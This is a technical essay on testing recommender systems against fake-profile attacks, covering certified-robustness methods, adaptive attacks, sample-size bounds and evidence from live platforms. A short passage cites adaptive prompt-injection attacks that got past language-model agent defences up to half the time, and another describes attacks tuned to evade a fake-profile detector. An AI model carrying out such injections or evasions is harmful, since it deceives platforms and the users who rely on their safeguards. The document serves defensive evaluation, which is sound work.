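Testing gives only an upper limit on a recommender's worst-case accuracy, since an untried attack may do more damage. Certified robustness gives a lower limit, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated budget, including those not yet invented, can push accuracy below a given level. If the worst tested attack leaves recall at 0.194 and a certificate guarantees 0.120, the true worst case lies between the two. A wide gap may mean that the tested attacks were weak or that the certified limit is well below the true worst case.

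### Voting among recommenders trained on small groups

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe a way to limit the damage from fake profiles by replacing one recommender with many:

1. Draw a random group of s users from the n users in the training data.
2. Train an ordinary recommender, of any type, on that group alone.
3. Let it vote for N′ items for each member of the group. It casts no votes for anyone else.
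4. Repeat with many groups and count each user's votes.
5. Recommend the N items with the most votes.

A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose groups include it. Suppose there are ten genuine users, one of them Alice. Each recommender learns from a group of three users and casts one vote per member. Alice belongs to 36 possible groups, one for each way to choose two of the other nine users. Those groups give item A 20 votes, item B 10 and item C 6, so her top-2 list is A and B. She would like both, along with two other items that got no votes.

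Adding one fake user creates nine new groups that contain both Alice and the fake user, one for each possible third member. The original 36 groups vote as before. The attacker therefore controls nine votes, enough to lift C above B but not above A.

| Fake users | Groups that include Alice | Of these, groups with a fake | Liked items guaranteed in her top 2 | Certified precision | Certified recall |
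|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 55 | 19 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 66 | 30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 78 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Certified precision is the guaranteed number of liked items divided by the length of the list, and certified recall is the same number divided by the number of hidden items the user would like. Both are averaged over the genuine users.

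Three fake users can't remove both A and B, because the attacker would have to lift two other items above A. That takes 15 extra votes for C and 21 for an item with no votes, a total of 36, and three fakes control only 30. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with an older method for classifiers that checks each item separately. In this example, the older method would guarantee nothing against two fakes, since their 19 votes could lift C above A. On MovieLens-10M, a data set of ten million film ratings, the older method's guarantee fell to zero with a single fake user.

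Real data has far too many possible groups to train on, so Jia and colleagues sampled 100,000 and calculated a confidence interval for each item's share of the votes. The proof uses the low end of the interval for items the user would like and the high end for all others. At their settings, the chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%. The guarantee applies to a vote among all possible groups, so a list based on a sample may differ where two items have almost equal shares of the votes.

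### What PORE costs and how fast its guarantee shrinks

Voting reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly, if at all. On MovieLens-100K, precision in the top 10 was 0.331 for a single item-based recommender and 0.333 for the vote. On MovieLens-1M, it fell from 0.270 to 0.263. With BPR as the base recommender, voting raised precision on both data sets. These comparisons used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the default groups of 200 and 500 in the certified experiments, but Jia and colleagues report similar clean accuracy across group sizes.

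Computation is a bigger obstacle. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, so training 100,000 recommenders on 200 users each means processing as many user records as about 21,000 training runs on the full dataset. The recommenders can be trained in parallel, but Jia and colleagues still cut their number to 1,000 for MovieLens-10M. Using fewer recommenders widens the confidence intervals and weakens the guarantee.

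Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, compared PORE with their own method on MovieLens-100K, using ten-item lists.

| Fake users | PORE, certified precision | Lai and colleagues, certified precision | PORE, certified recall | Lai and colleagues, certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
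| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Against ten fake users, about 1% of the number of genuine users and a common budget in recent attack studies, PORE guarantees only 7% of its clean precision, or about one suitable item for every seven users. Even against three, it guarantees only 28%, so it couldn't certify a 95% retention floor. Ten fake users may not be able to do as much damage as the 7% figure allows, but the proof can't rule it out.

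The bound shrinks quickly as fake users are added, because most groups soon contain at least one. Among groups of 200 that include a given genuine user, about 21% contain a fake user when there is one in the data, about 51% when there are three, and about 91% when there are ten. Smaller groups would contain fewer fake users, but a recommender trained on fewer people is less accurate. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fall to zero when there are many fake users.

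They also assume a very strong attacker, who knows everything about the recommender and can make each fake user rate all 1,682 films. Lai and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by limiting each fake user to ten ratings. They delete each user with a fixed probability, rather than drawing groups of a fixed size, and then randomly delete some of the remaining users' ratings. If both deletion rates are 90%, 82% of the training sets contain no ratings from any of three fake users. The share would be 73% if they deleted only users and 4% if they deleted only ratings.

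Part of the improvement over PORE therefore comes from assuming a weaker attacker. Genuine users in this data set rated 106 films on average, so PORE's guarantee covers a fake profile of ordinary length, but the guarantee from Lai and colleagues does not.

### Promotion of a chosen item

PORE's certified precision guarantees that each user's recommendation list contains a minimum number of suitable items, but it doesn't restrict what fills the other places. A promoted item, such as the kettle, needs only one of those places in each list to reach every user. Jia and colleagues designed the method for untargeted attacks and left a limit on promotion to future work.

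Their theorem can provide such a limit for a single named item because it works with any set of items the tester chooses. The tester can choose every item except the target. If the theorem proves that a user's whole list must come from that set, the target can't appear on the list. In Alice's case, one fake user can give at most nine votes to an item that had none, and B has ten, so the item can't enter her top 2. Two fake users could get it in. The fraction of users for whom the proof fails is an upper limit on the target hit rate.

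At PORE's default settings for MovieLens-100K, however, that ceiling would be 100% even with one fake user. The fake user would control votes equal to 27% of a user's total before the attack, while the tenth item on a list can't have more than 10% of the votes when each recommender casts one. Smaller groups or more votes per recommender might produce a useful limit.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published certificate designed for targeted promotion or for sequential recommenders. The newer defences in the survey by Wang and colleagues include detectors based on language models, which provide no guarantee against attacks they miss.

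### Bounding the worst change to a history

A certificate for a finished model can work directly with its formula. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*, did this for a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user will want an item. A factorisation machine reads a long row of zeros and ones that record facts such as the user's identity, the item's brand and the items in the user's history. Its score is

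f(x) = w₀ + sum of wᵢxᵢ + sum of ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

Each entry xᵢ is 0 or 1, wᵢ is its weight, and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the extra effect of entries i and j appearing together. The model predicts "yes" when the score is positive.

An attacker may insert up to q items into the history. Because the effect of each insertion depends on the others, finding the worst set of insertions is an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly for every large case. Liu and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the change an attacker can cause. They add the q largest individual effects to the largest pair effects, even if these come from different items.

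Suppose the attacker can insert two items to change the recommender's prediction from no to yes. A teapot would add 2 to the score, a mug 1 and a tray 1. Inserting the teapot and mug together adds another 0.5, the teapot and tray 0.2, and the mug and tray 1.5. The example leaves out each item's interaction with itself. The cautious bound adds the two largest individual effects to the largest pair effect, giving 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, although no real pair adds more than 3.5.

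A prediction with a clean score of −5 is certified, because the score stays below zero even at the bound. With a clean score of −3, inserting the teapot and then the mug changes the answer, so the prediction is not robust. A clean score of −4 is undecided, because the bound allows the score to cross zero but the search finds no pair of insertions that makes it cross.

The search inserts the most harmful item first, then the next most harmful. On Frappe, a data set of app use, two of these insertions changed 35.4% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for two random insertions. Liu and colleagues then trained the model on its worst-case scores instead of its ordinary scores. The table gives the average number of insertions that a prediction provably withstands.

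| Data set | Certified insertions, ordinary → robust training | Accuracy (%), ordinary → robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Frappe | 1.60 → 5.26 | 93.88 → 92.58 |
| Amazon | 1.81 → 7.44 | 74.62 → 73.49 |
| Yelp | 1.56 → 3.36 | 80.44 → 78.73 |

The gain is large for a loss of one or two percentage points in accuracy. However, another table in the paper lists 77.73% for what appears to be the same Yelp model, which would make the loss on Yelp 2.7 points. Training against more insertions strengthened the guarantee but lowered accuracy further.

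The certificate covers only insertions, not deletions or substitutions. It also guarantees only that a yes-or-no prediction stays the same. An item can rise many places in a list without its score crossing zero, so a tester can't turn the certified number of insertions into a limit on the target hit rate. The proof also doesn't apply to models such as SASRec, which use the order of a history and a different formula.

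### Why random noise suits pictures better than histories

The usual certificate for images, *randomised smoothing*, doesn't depend on the model's formula. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes it, the method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the picture barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't greatly change how many of them get each answer.

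Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of smoothing difficult for recommenders because a purchase history can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly lighter. A user can't buy a fraction of an item, and adjacent catalogue numbers may belong to unrelated items.

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses other kinds of noise to extend the guarantees to discrete data in which an attacker may change a limited number of entries. But most histories contain only a small fraction of the catalogue. If a user has bought 50 of 10,000 items and the noise flips each entry with a probability of 1%, it removes half a genuine purchase on average and adds about 100 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) adapts the noise to sparse data by using separate probabilities for additions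 and deletions.

Noise that only deletes entries adds no false purchases, but it shortens the history. To remove both of two inserted entries 64% of the time, it must delete each entry with 80% probability, which leaves about ten of the user's 50 genuine purchases. The guarantee is useful only if the recommender works well with that little information.

Long histories add another difficulty. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) notes that guarantees weaken as a stream of inputs grows if each prediction depends on everything before it. It addresses this with models that read only a fixed number of recent inputs, as many sequential recommenders do, but it doesn't test recommenders. It also says conventional smoothing needs about a million model runs per robust output. At 10,000 histories a second, producing one such output for each of the marketplace's 50,000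 users would take 58 days.

### A guarantee about unwanted content

Some guarantees concern harm to users rather than accuracy. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines risk-controlling recommenders, which limit the average share of unwanted items in a list. These recommenders predict how likely each user is to press "Not Interested" on an item and remove items whose predicted likelihood is above a threshold. They can fill the gaps with items the user has already seen and not flagged.

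The platform sets the threshold using feedback from Q users held back from training. It picks the mildest filter that satisfies

Q / (Q + 1) × average share of flagged items + 1 / (Q + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable share. The guarantee assumes that future users resemble the held-back ones, as if the platform had drawn both at random from the same population, and that stricter filtering never increases the share of unwanted items. It covers the average, so an individual may still see more than α.

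Coordinated users can press the button on items they have no objection to. This makes the content look worse than it is, so the platform filters more strictly for everyone. If K of the Q users coordinate, the limit for the others falls to

α − K / (Q + 1) × average share of items flagged by the coordinated users

With 999 held-back users and a 2% limit on unwanted content, ten people who flag everything would reduce the limit for everyone else to about 1%. The other users would get less unwanted content than the platform promised, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse their recommendations become.

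De Toni and colleagues simulated this with data from the video platform Kuaishou, where genuine users flag about 0.002% of items. The platform's goal was to cut unwanted content by 25%. When 0.2% of the held-back users coordinated and each flagged 10% of the items they saw, the most damaging strategy lowered other users' NDCG@20 by about 10 percentage points and Recall@20 by about 60. The paper reports these drops as percentages, but its formula subtracts the scores without dividing by the clean score. That strategy requires access to the platform's hidden risk scores. A strategy based on visible like counts lowered the two metrics by about 2 and 10 points. With 1% of users coordinating, other users had already seen up to 80% of the items in their lists.

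When the coordinated users flagged one category of video, its exposure fell no more than when they flagged the same number of random videos, because the threshold depends on how many items users flag, not on which ones. The experiment tested only one category, and existing biases in the recommender could still make the stricter filter affect some categories more than others.

Giving each user a separate threshold stops one person's reports from affecting anyone else's list. Under the strongest attack, with 1% of users coordinating, this improved NDCG@20 by up to 0.3 and almost eliminated the repeated items. The comparison includes only attacked runs, so part of the gain may come from personal thresholds working better even without an attack. Personal thresholds also need much more data per person. The formula requires 1 / (Q + 1) to be at most α, where Q is now the number of that user's held-back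 interactions, so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 held-back interactions. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset threshold and adjusting it as feedback arrives, but users have no individual guarantee until they have enough interactions.

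## What passing and failing a test establish

Suppose the kettle marketplace's recommender passes a fake-profile test. The operator might like to announce that it is robust, but the test supports a narrower claim:

> Version 4.2 of the matrix-factorisation model was retrained once, from scratch, on data up to 30 September. When a random, bandwagon or RevAdv attack added 500 fake users with at most 20 actions each, none of 50 randomly drawn items gained more than 0.5 percentage points in top-10 target hit rate.

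| Condition | In the test | What "robust" would also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Actions up to 30 September | The Christmas season, a new country |
| Model | Version 4.2 | Every later version |
| Retraining | Once, from scratch | Nightly updates to an existing model |
| Attacks | Random, bandwagon, RevAdv | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Budget | 500 fake users, 20 actions each | Larger campaigns |
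| List length | K = 10 | The 50 candidates passed to a re-ranking model |
| Targets | 50 random items | The rest of the catalogue |
| Measure | Added target exposure | Lost accuracy, side effects on other items |

Changing one condition can reverse a test's result, as happened with NeuMF in the ShillingREC tests when K rose from 10 to 50.

### Failing against an unrealistic attacker

A system fails the test if a single attack succeeds, and that disproves the broad claim that it is robust, however many other attacks failed. But a fail also depends on the conditions of the test. If an attacker with the marketplace's complete interaction data, the model's parameters and 10,000 accounts raises one kettle's exposure by three points, an ordinary seller still may not be able to do the same.

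*Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on recommenders for relying on data that real platforms often keep private. Some assume that the attacker has every recorded interaction, and another needs a large part of them. In their overview of attacks, Cheng and colleagues mark five as needing the victim model's parameters. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 industrial practitioners about the six most studied kinds of attack on AI systems in general. They found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often gave the attacker information that real attackers rarely have.

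The number of fake accounts a test assumes can be just as unrealistic. *IndirectAD* points out that on a platform with a million users, 1% of the users means 10,000 accounts, while 0.05% means 500.

A tester can measure how much an attacker gains from extra knowledge. Yang, Gong and Cai did this in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017) for recommenders that produce "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. In a simulated catalogue of 100,000 items, one attacker knew how often people had viewed each pair of items together, and another saw only the public recommendation lists. The second attacker still achieved almost a third of the first one's added exposure. If that ratio held for the marketplace, a recommender that exceeded its limit tenfold against the first attacker would also fail against the second, but one that exceeded it twofold might pass. A failure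 by a wide margin therefore deserves attention even if the test gave the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have.

After a system fails a test, the tester should repeat the attack with fewer accounts and with less of the data visible to the attacker. A result such as "fails from about 300 accounts upwards, if the attacker sees 10% of the data" is far more useful to an operator than "fails".

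### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

A developer who knows which attacks a test will use can tune the defence to those attacks, for instance by choosing the detector threshold that gives them the lowest target hit rate. The recommender may then pass the test but still be vulnerable to other attacks.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses without such tuning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings against existing defences, so these attacks may work badly or fail against a new one. One reason is gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that guide the attacker's search, so the search fails even though harmful inputs exist. The paper calls resistance to attacks not adapted to the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

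*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends adaptive attacks, which it defines as attacks built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the specification of the attacker.

A defence that survives an adaptive attack may still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A tester therefore has to study the particular defence rather than take an attack from a library such as ShillingREC. The result depends partly on the tester's skill and time, so the test report should state who tried and for how long.

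Similar gaps appear in tests of language-model agents, which attackers can mislead with instructions hidden in the text the agents read. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped most attacks in a fixed set let up to 50% through once the attacks adapted to them. The experiment used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also treats non-adaptive attacks as useful only for a baseline.

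For recommenders, *IndirectAD* contains a small experiment of this kind. It tested versions of the attack that linked the trigger item with the target in only some of the fake profiles, to see whether the simple check for unusual item combinations would still detect them. The table gives results on Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users.

| Attack | Target hit rate, top 20 (%) | Detector's AUC (0.5 is chance) |
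|---|---|---|
| Earlier direct attack | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.60 |
| *IndirectAD*, link in all fake profiles | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Link in half of them | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Link in 30% of them | 0.40 ± 0.11 | 0.61 |

The last version was about as hard to detect as the earlier attack, but it lost nearly half of the original's hit rate, and its remaining lead over the earlier attack was within the spread. Evading the detector weakened the promotion but didn't stop it. A tester who ran only the original version would have overrated the detector, and the AUC alone would not have shown the drop in hit rate.

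### The case against planning for the strongest attacker

Some researchers object that operators learn little about their risk from tests that assume very capable attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about network intrusion detection systems. Real intruders can't see such a system's gradients, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. The paper cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that researchers had presented as realistic. In some, the attacker would have had to ignore an easier way to reach the same goal, and in others, success would not have given the attacker what they wanted.

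The kettle seller could also pay for reviews, which is easier. But the objection applies only partly to recommenders. Although outsiders rarely see a recommender's parameters, anyone can see its recommendations, so an attacker can check whether the fake activity is working and adjust it. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a platform that finds a fake profile usually can't tell whether a person or an optimisation program chose its clicks.

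The objection is strongest against tests that assume unlimited knowledge, which an adaptive attack doesn't require. A seller who switches to older accounts after noticing that the platform keeps deleting new ones is adapting while knowing almost nothing about the model. The test plan should therefore set the attacker's knowledge and effort separately. It makes sense to base the verdict on an attacker who has realistic access and works hard, and to report any white-box run separately as a worst case.

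### How much 50 targets can show

In the marketplace test, none of the 50 targets exceeded the exposure limit. Suppose that a share p of all items in the catalogue would exceed it under the same attacks. The chance that 50 random draws miss all of those items is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

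Up to about 6% of the catalogue could still exceed the limit, which is more than 1,100 products in a shop with 20,000.

| Random targets tested, none over the limit | Share of items that could still exceed it (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 299 | 1.0 |

Dividing 3 by the number of targets gives nearly the same answer for the larger samples. If one of the 50 targets exceeds the limit, the upper bound rises to about 9%.

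The calculation assumes that the test detects every item that is over the limit. If noise hides one in five of these items, the bound for 50 targets rises from 5.8% to about 7.3%. The calculation also assumes that the tester drew the targets at random from the whole catalogue, but attackers don't choose at random. Sellers promote their own products, which are often new or unpopular. If only ten of the 50 targets were products of this kind, up to 26% of such products could still exceed the limit. An operator who worries mainly about new products should draw most of the targets from them.

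No similar formula covers untried attacks, because the attacks in a test aren't a random sample of all possible attacks. Testing more targets lowers the 6%, but the result still applies only to the attacks that the tester ran. Only a certificate can cover untried attacks, and it does so only if its assumptions hold.

### What offline tests leave out

Nearly all the evidence on recommender attacks comes from offline experiments that add simulated fake users to small public data sets. One percent of the users in MovieLens-1M is 60 accounts, and nobody knows whether adding fake accounts equal to 1% of a large shop's users would have the same effect.

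Offline tests can make attacks look easier than they are because they usually add every fake user to the training data. A live platform may block some accounts at registration, limit how fast the rest can act and delete others later.

To measure how well such checks work, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for its own non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). For €252 it received engagement from 30,011 identifiable fake accounts.

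| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks (%) | Fake engagement still online after four weeks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96 | 70 |
| X | 82 | 43 |
| YouTube | 55 | 56 |
| Bluesky | 55 | 100 |
| Facebook | 39 | 79 |
| Instagram | 22 | 84 |
| TikTok | 4 | 68 or 83 |

The report's table and text give different figures for TikTok. On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024, but that average weights each platform equally, and individual rates ranged from 4% to 96%. An offline test that assumes no account checks would be far too pessimistic for VKontakte and about right for TikTok.

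In the VKontakte row, the platform deleted almost all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Deleting an account that a detector has flagged does not help a recommender that trains on likes if the account's likes stay in the training data. Speed also matters, because a recommender that retrains every night could learn from an account for more than a month before a five-week check found it gone. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not measure whether the purchased engagement changed anyone's recommendations.

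Other omissions can make attacks look weaker. Most offline tests retrain the model only once. On a live service, people react to the promoted item, and the next model learns from their reactions. Suppose an attack puts the kettle into 2,500 users' lists and 4% of those users click on it. The platform then deletes 450 of the 500 fake users together with their clicks. The next training run still includes 50 fake clicks on the kettle and 100 genuine ones, which a fake-user detector should not remove.

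Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed such feedback in a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. To reduce late-night use, the platform, not an attacker, temporarily boosted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead, overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning that some users liked celebrity content more than its earlier recommendations had reflected, and giving that content more weight afterwards.

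An attack that promotes a bad kettle could weaken as the model is retrained, because the model also learns from people who see the kettle and don't click. A tester can check whether an attack strengthens or weakens by simulating clicks over several rounds of retraining, once with a high click rate and once with a low one. The result will depend on those assumed rates, so the report should give them.

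### The fake co-visit experiments of 2017

The most extensive published test on live services is now almost ten years old. After their simulations, Yang and colleagues attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. All five showed lists of related items, which the researchers believed depended largely on co-visits, meaning that the same person had viewed both items. In its simplest form, the similarity behind such a list is

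similarity of i and j = number of co-visits of i and j / (views of i × views of j)

A program repeatedly viewed a target together with other items, called anchors, so that the target would appear in the recommendation lists beside those anchors. On each service, the researchers chose 20 random targets to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating data they couldn't see and three weeks attacking, making around 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp.

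On YouTube, the attack succeeded with more than half of the chosen anchors. On average, each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 others, which had over 600,000 views between them. The effect was smaller elsewhere. Promoted restaurants appeared in the lists of more than 20 others on Yelp, and promoted people gained about 15 appearances on LinkedIn. The attack did worse on eBay than on YouTube, partly because eBay didn't show view counts, so the researchers wasted some of the budget on bad estimates. eBay also gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors. None of the five services challenged the program with a CAPTCHA.

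The experiments showed that fake behaviour could pass through real account checks and real updates, which an offline test can't show. They measured exposure less well. The 600,000 views are past views of the anchor videos, not a count of people who saw the target. The researchers chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views because more popular videos would have taken more resources than they had. They also report no comparison with untouched items over the same three weeks. Related-item lists change on their own, so some of the demoted items might have dropped out anyway.

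The results also come from services that have since changed. Google had already published a deep-learning recommender for YouTube by then, and Yang and colleagues left open whether their attack would work on it. But the basic idea stayed relevant to shops. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe attackers who use fake clicks to tie low-quality products to popular ones, and test a detector for this attack on real shopping data.

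### Recent evidence from live platforms

As of December 2026, no later public experiment seems to have measured how far fake profiles move a chosen item on a large shop or video site. Outsiders who try this risk affecting real users, as Yang and colleagues did, and platforms rarely give them permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that large platforms routinely experiment on their own users but seldom let academics do so. The main exception it gives is Meta's work with independent researchers on the 2020 US election, which studied feed ranking and political attitudes, not attacks.

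Platforms' own enforcement figures are a poor guide to how well they catch fake activity. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, X published no enforcement updates during their study, Meta reported removals for Facebook but not for Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky gave only partial annual figures. TikTok published the most detail, yet it removed the smallest share of the fake accounts. Even complete removal counts wouldn't show how much promotion got through.

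A regulator could obtain better evidence. In December 2024 the European Commission began investigating TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards* (ABC News) reports that the investigation covers the risk that coordinated fake activity or automation manipulated TikTok's recommendations. TikTok said it had protected the integrity of its platform in more than 150 elections. *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024* (Costache, 2026) reports that the investigation was still running on 9 October 2026. The Commission has therefore not yet established how far anyone changed the recommendations.

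The Romanian case also shows how a system can pass a test that doesn't cover the real threat. According to allegations in declassified files, the campaign for one candidate included $381,000 in payments to TikTok influencers. Influencers are real people with real followers, so a test that adds only fake profiles would not cover that part of the campaign.

Platform staff can test more realistically without exposing users to an attack. They can copy the production system, send simulated fake accounts through the real registration checks and detectors, retrain the copy with whatever gets through, and compare its recommendation lists with those produced without the fake accounts. This test includes the account checks and the full data set, but it still has to simulate how users would react.

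### How to read a test report

A reader can check a report in this order:

1. Find the clean run and calculate the effect from the raw figures.
2. Look for a model on which the attack worked. An attack that moves nothing anywhere may simply be broken.
3. Convert the budget into accounts and actions on the platform in question, and ask who could afford them.
4. Compare K with the number of items that users see or that a second model re-ranks.
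5. Count the targets, find out how the tester chose them and look up the matching bound.
6. Check whether anyone adapted an attack to the defence.
7. Check the date of the pass mark against the date of the first attacked run.
8. Write out the claim with all its conditions and compare it with the report's headline.

Some omissions void the conclusion, while others only narrow it.

| Missing from the report | Consequence |
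|---|---|
| Clean run | Void, because nobody can calculate the attack's effect |
| Number of fake users, or of actions or edits | A pass is void, since the attack may have been trivial; nobody can judge how serious a fail is |
| K, or the definition of a hit | Any verdict on exposure is void |
| Evidence that the attack works on some model | A pass is void |
| What the attacker knew | A fail shows a weakness but not who could exploit it |
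| How the tester chose the targets | The verdict covers only those items |
| Spread between runs | A result near the limit is undecided |
| An adaptive attack | A pass covers only the named attacks |
| Proof that the limit came first | The measurements stand, but the verdict needs a fresh test |

For tests of recommenders made of language-model agents, the eight sources of variation identified by Hu and colleagues belong on the list too.

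Wang, Lian and colleagues tested triple cooperative defence in what their abstract describes as extensive experiments, and they report that it improved robustness significantly more than rival defences did. They did well to report clean runs, use attacks that clearly work on the undefended model and average 30 repetitions. But the data sets have 796, 943 and 6,040 users, so the 3% budget amounts to about 24, 28 and 181 fake accounts. The attackers have limited knowledge, and the defended model is always a form of matrix factorisation. The researchers used recommendation lists of 50 items, partly because long lists make differences between defences easier to see.

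All five attacks also existed before the defence, and none takes account of how it works. An adaptive tester would check whether fake profiles can make two of the defence's three models agree on a high rating for the target, because the defence would then pass that rating on to the third. Without such a check, the results apply only to five known attacks on small rating data sets, and don't show that the defence would hold against someone who had read the paper.

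### When to test again

A verdict applies to the system that the tester examined, so the operator should repeat the test after a change to any condition that could affect the result:

- **Model:** a new architecture or training objective, a different history length, or a switch from full retraining to nightly updates. For a recommender that reads text, a new language model or new instructions count as well.
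- **Data:** a new country or product category, a new source such as reviews, a different rule for filtering rare items, or a large change in the number of users.
- **Defences:** any change to a detector, its threshold, the account checks or the way the platform deletes fake activity.
- **Display:** a longer list or a new re-ranking stage.
- **Attacks:** a newly published method that works within the tested budget, or an incident on the platform that the specification doesn't cover.

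*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to take the modification into account. If testers only rerun the old attacks, a developer could patch the one weakness that the last test found and pass the next test despite a similar weakness elsewhere.

A platform that retrains every night can't run a full test every day. It can repeat the most damaging known attack on a few fixed targets at regular intervals, and run the full test when the attack's result or the clean accuracy moves outside the range seen in earlier runs. It can also run a small test with manipulated histories on every new model before release.
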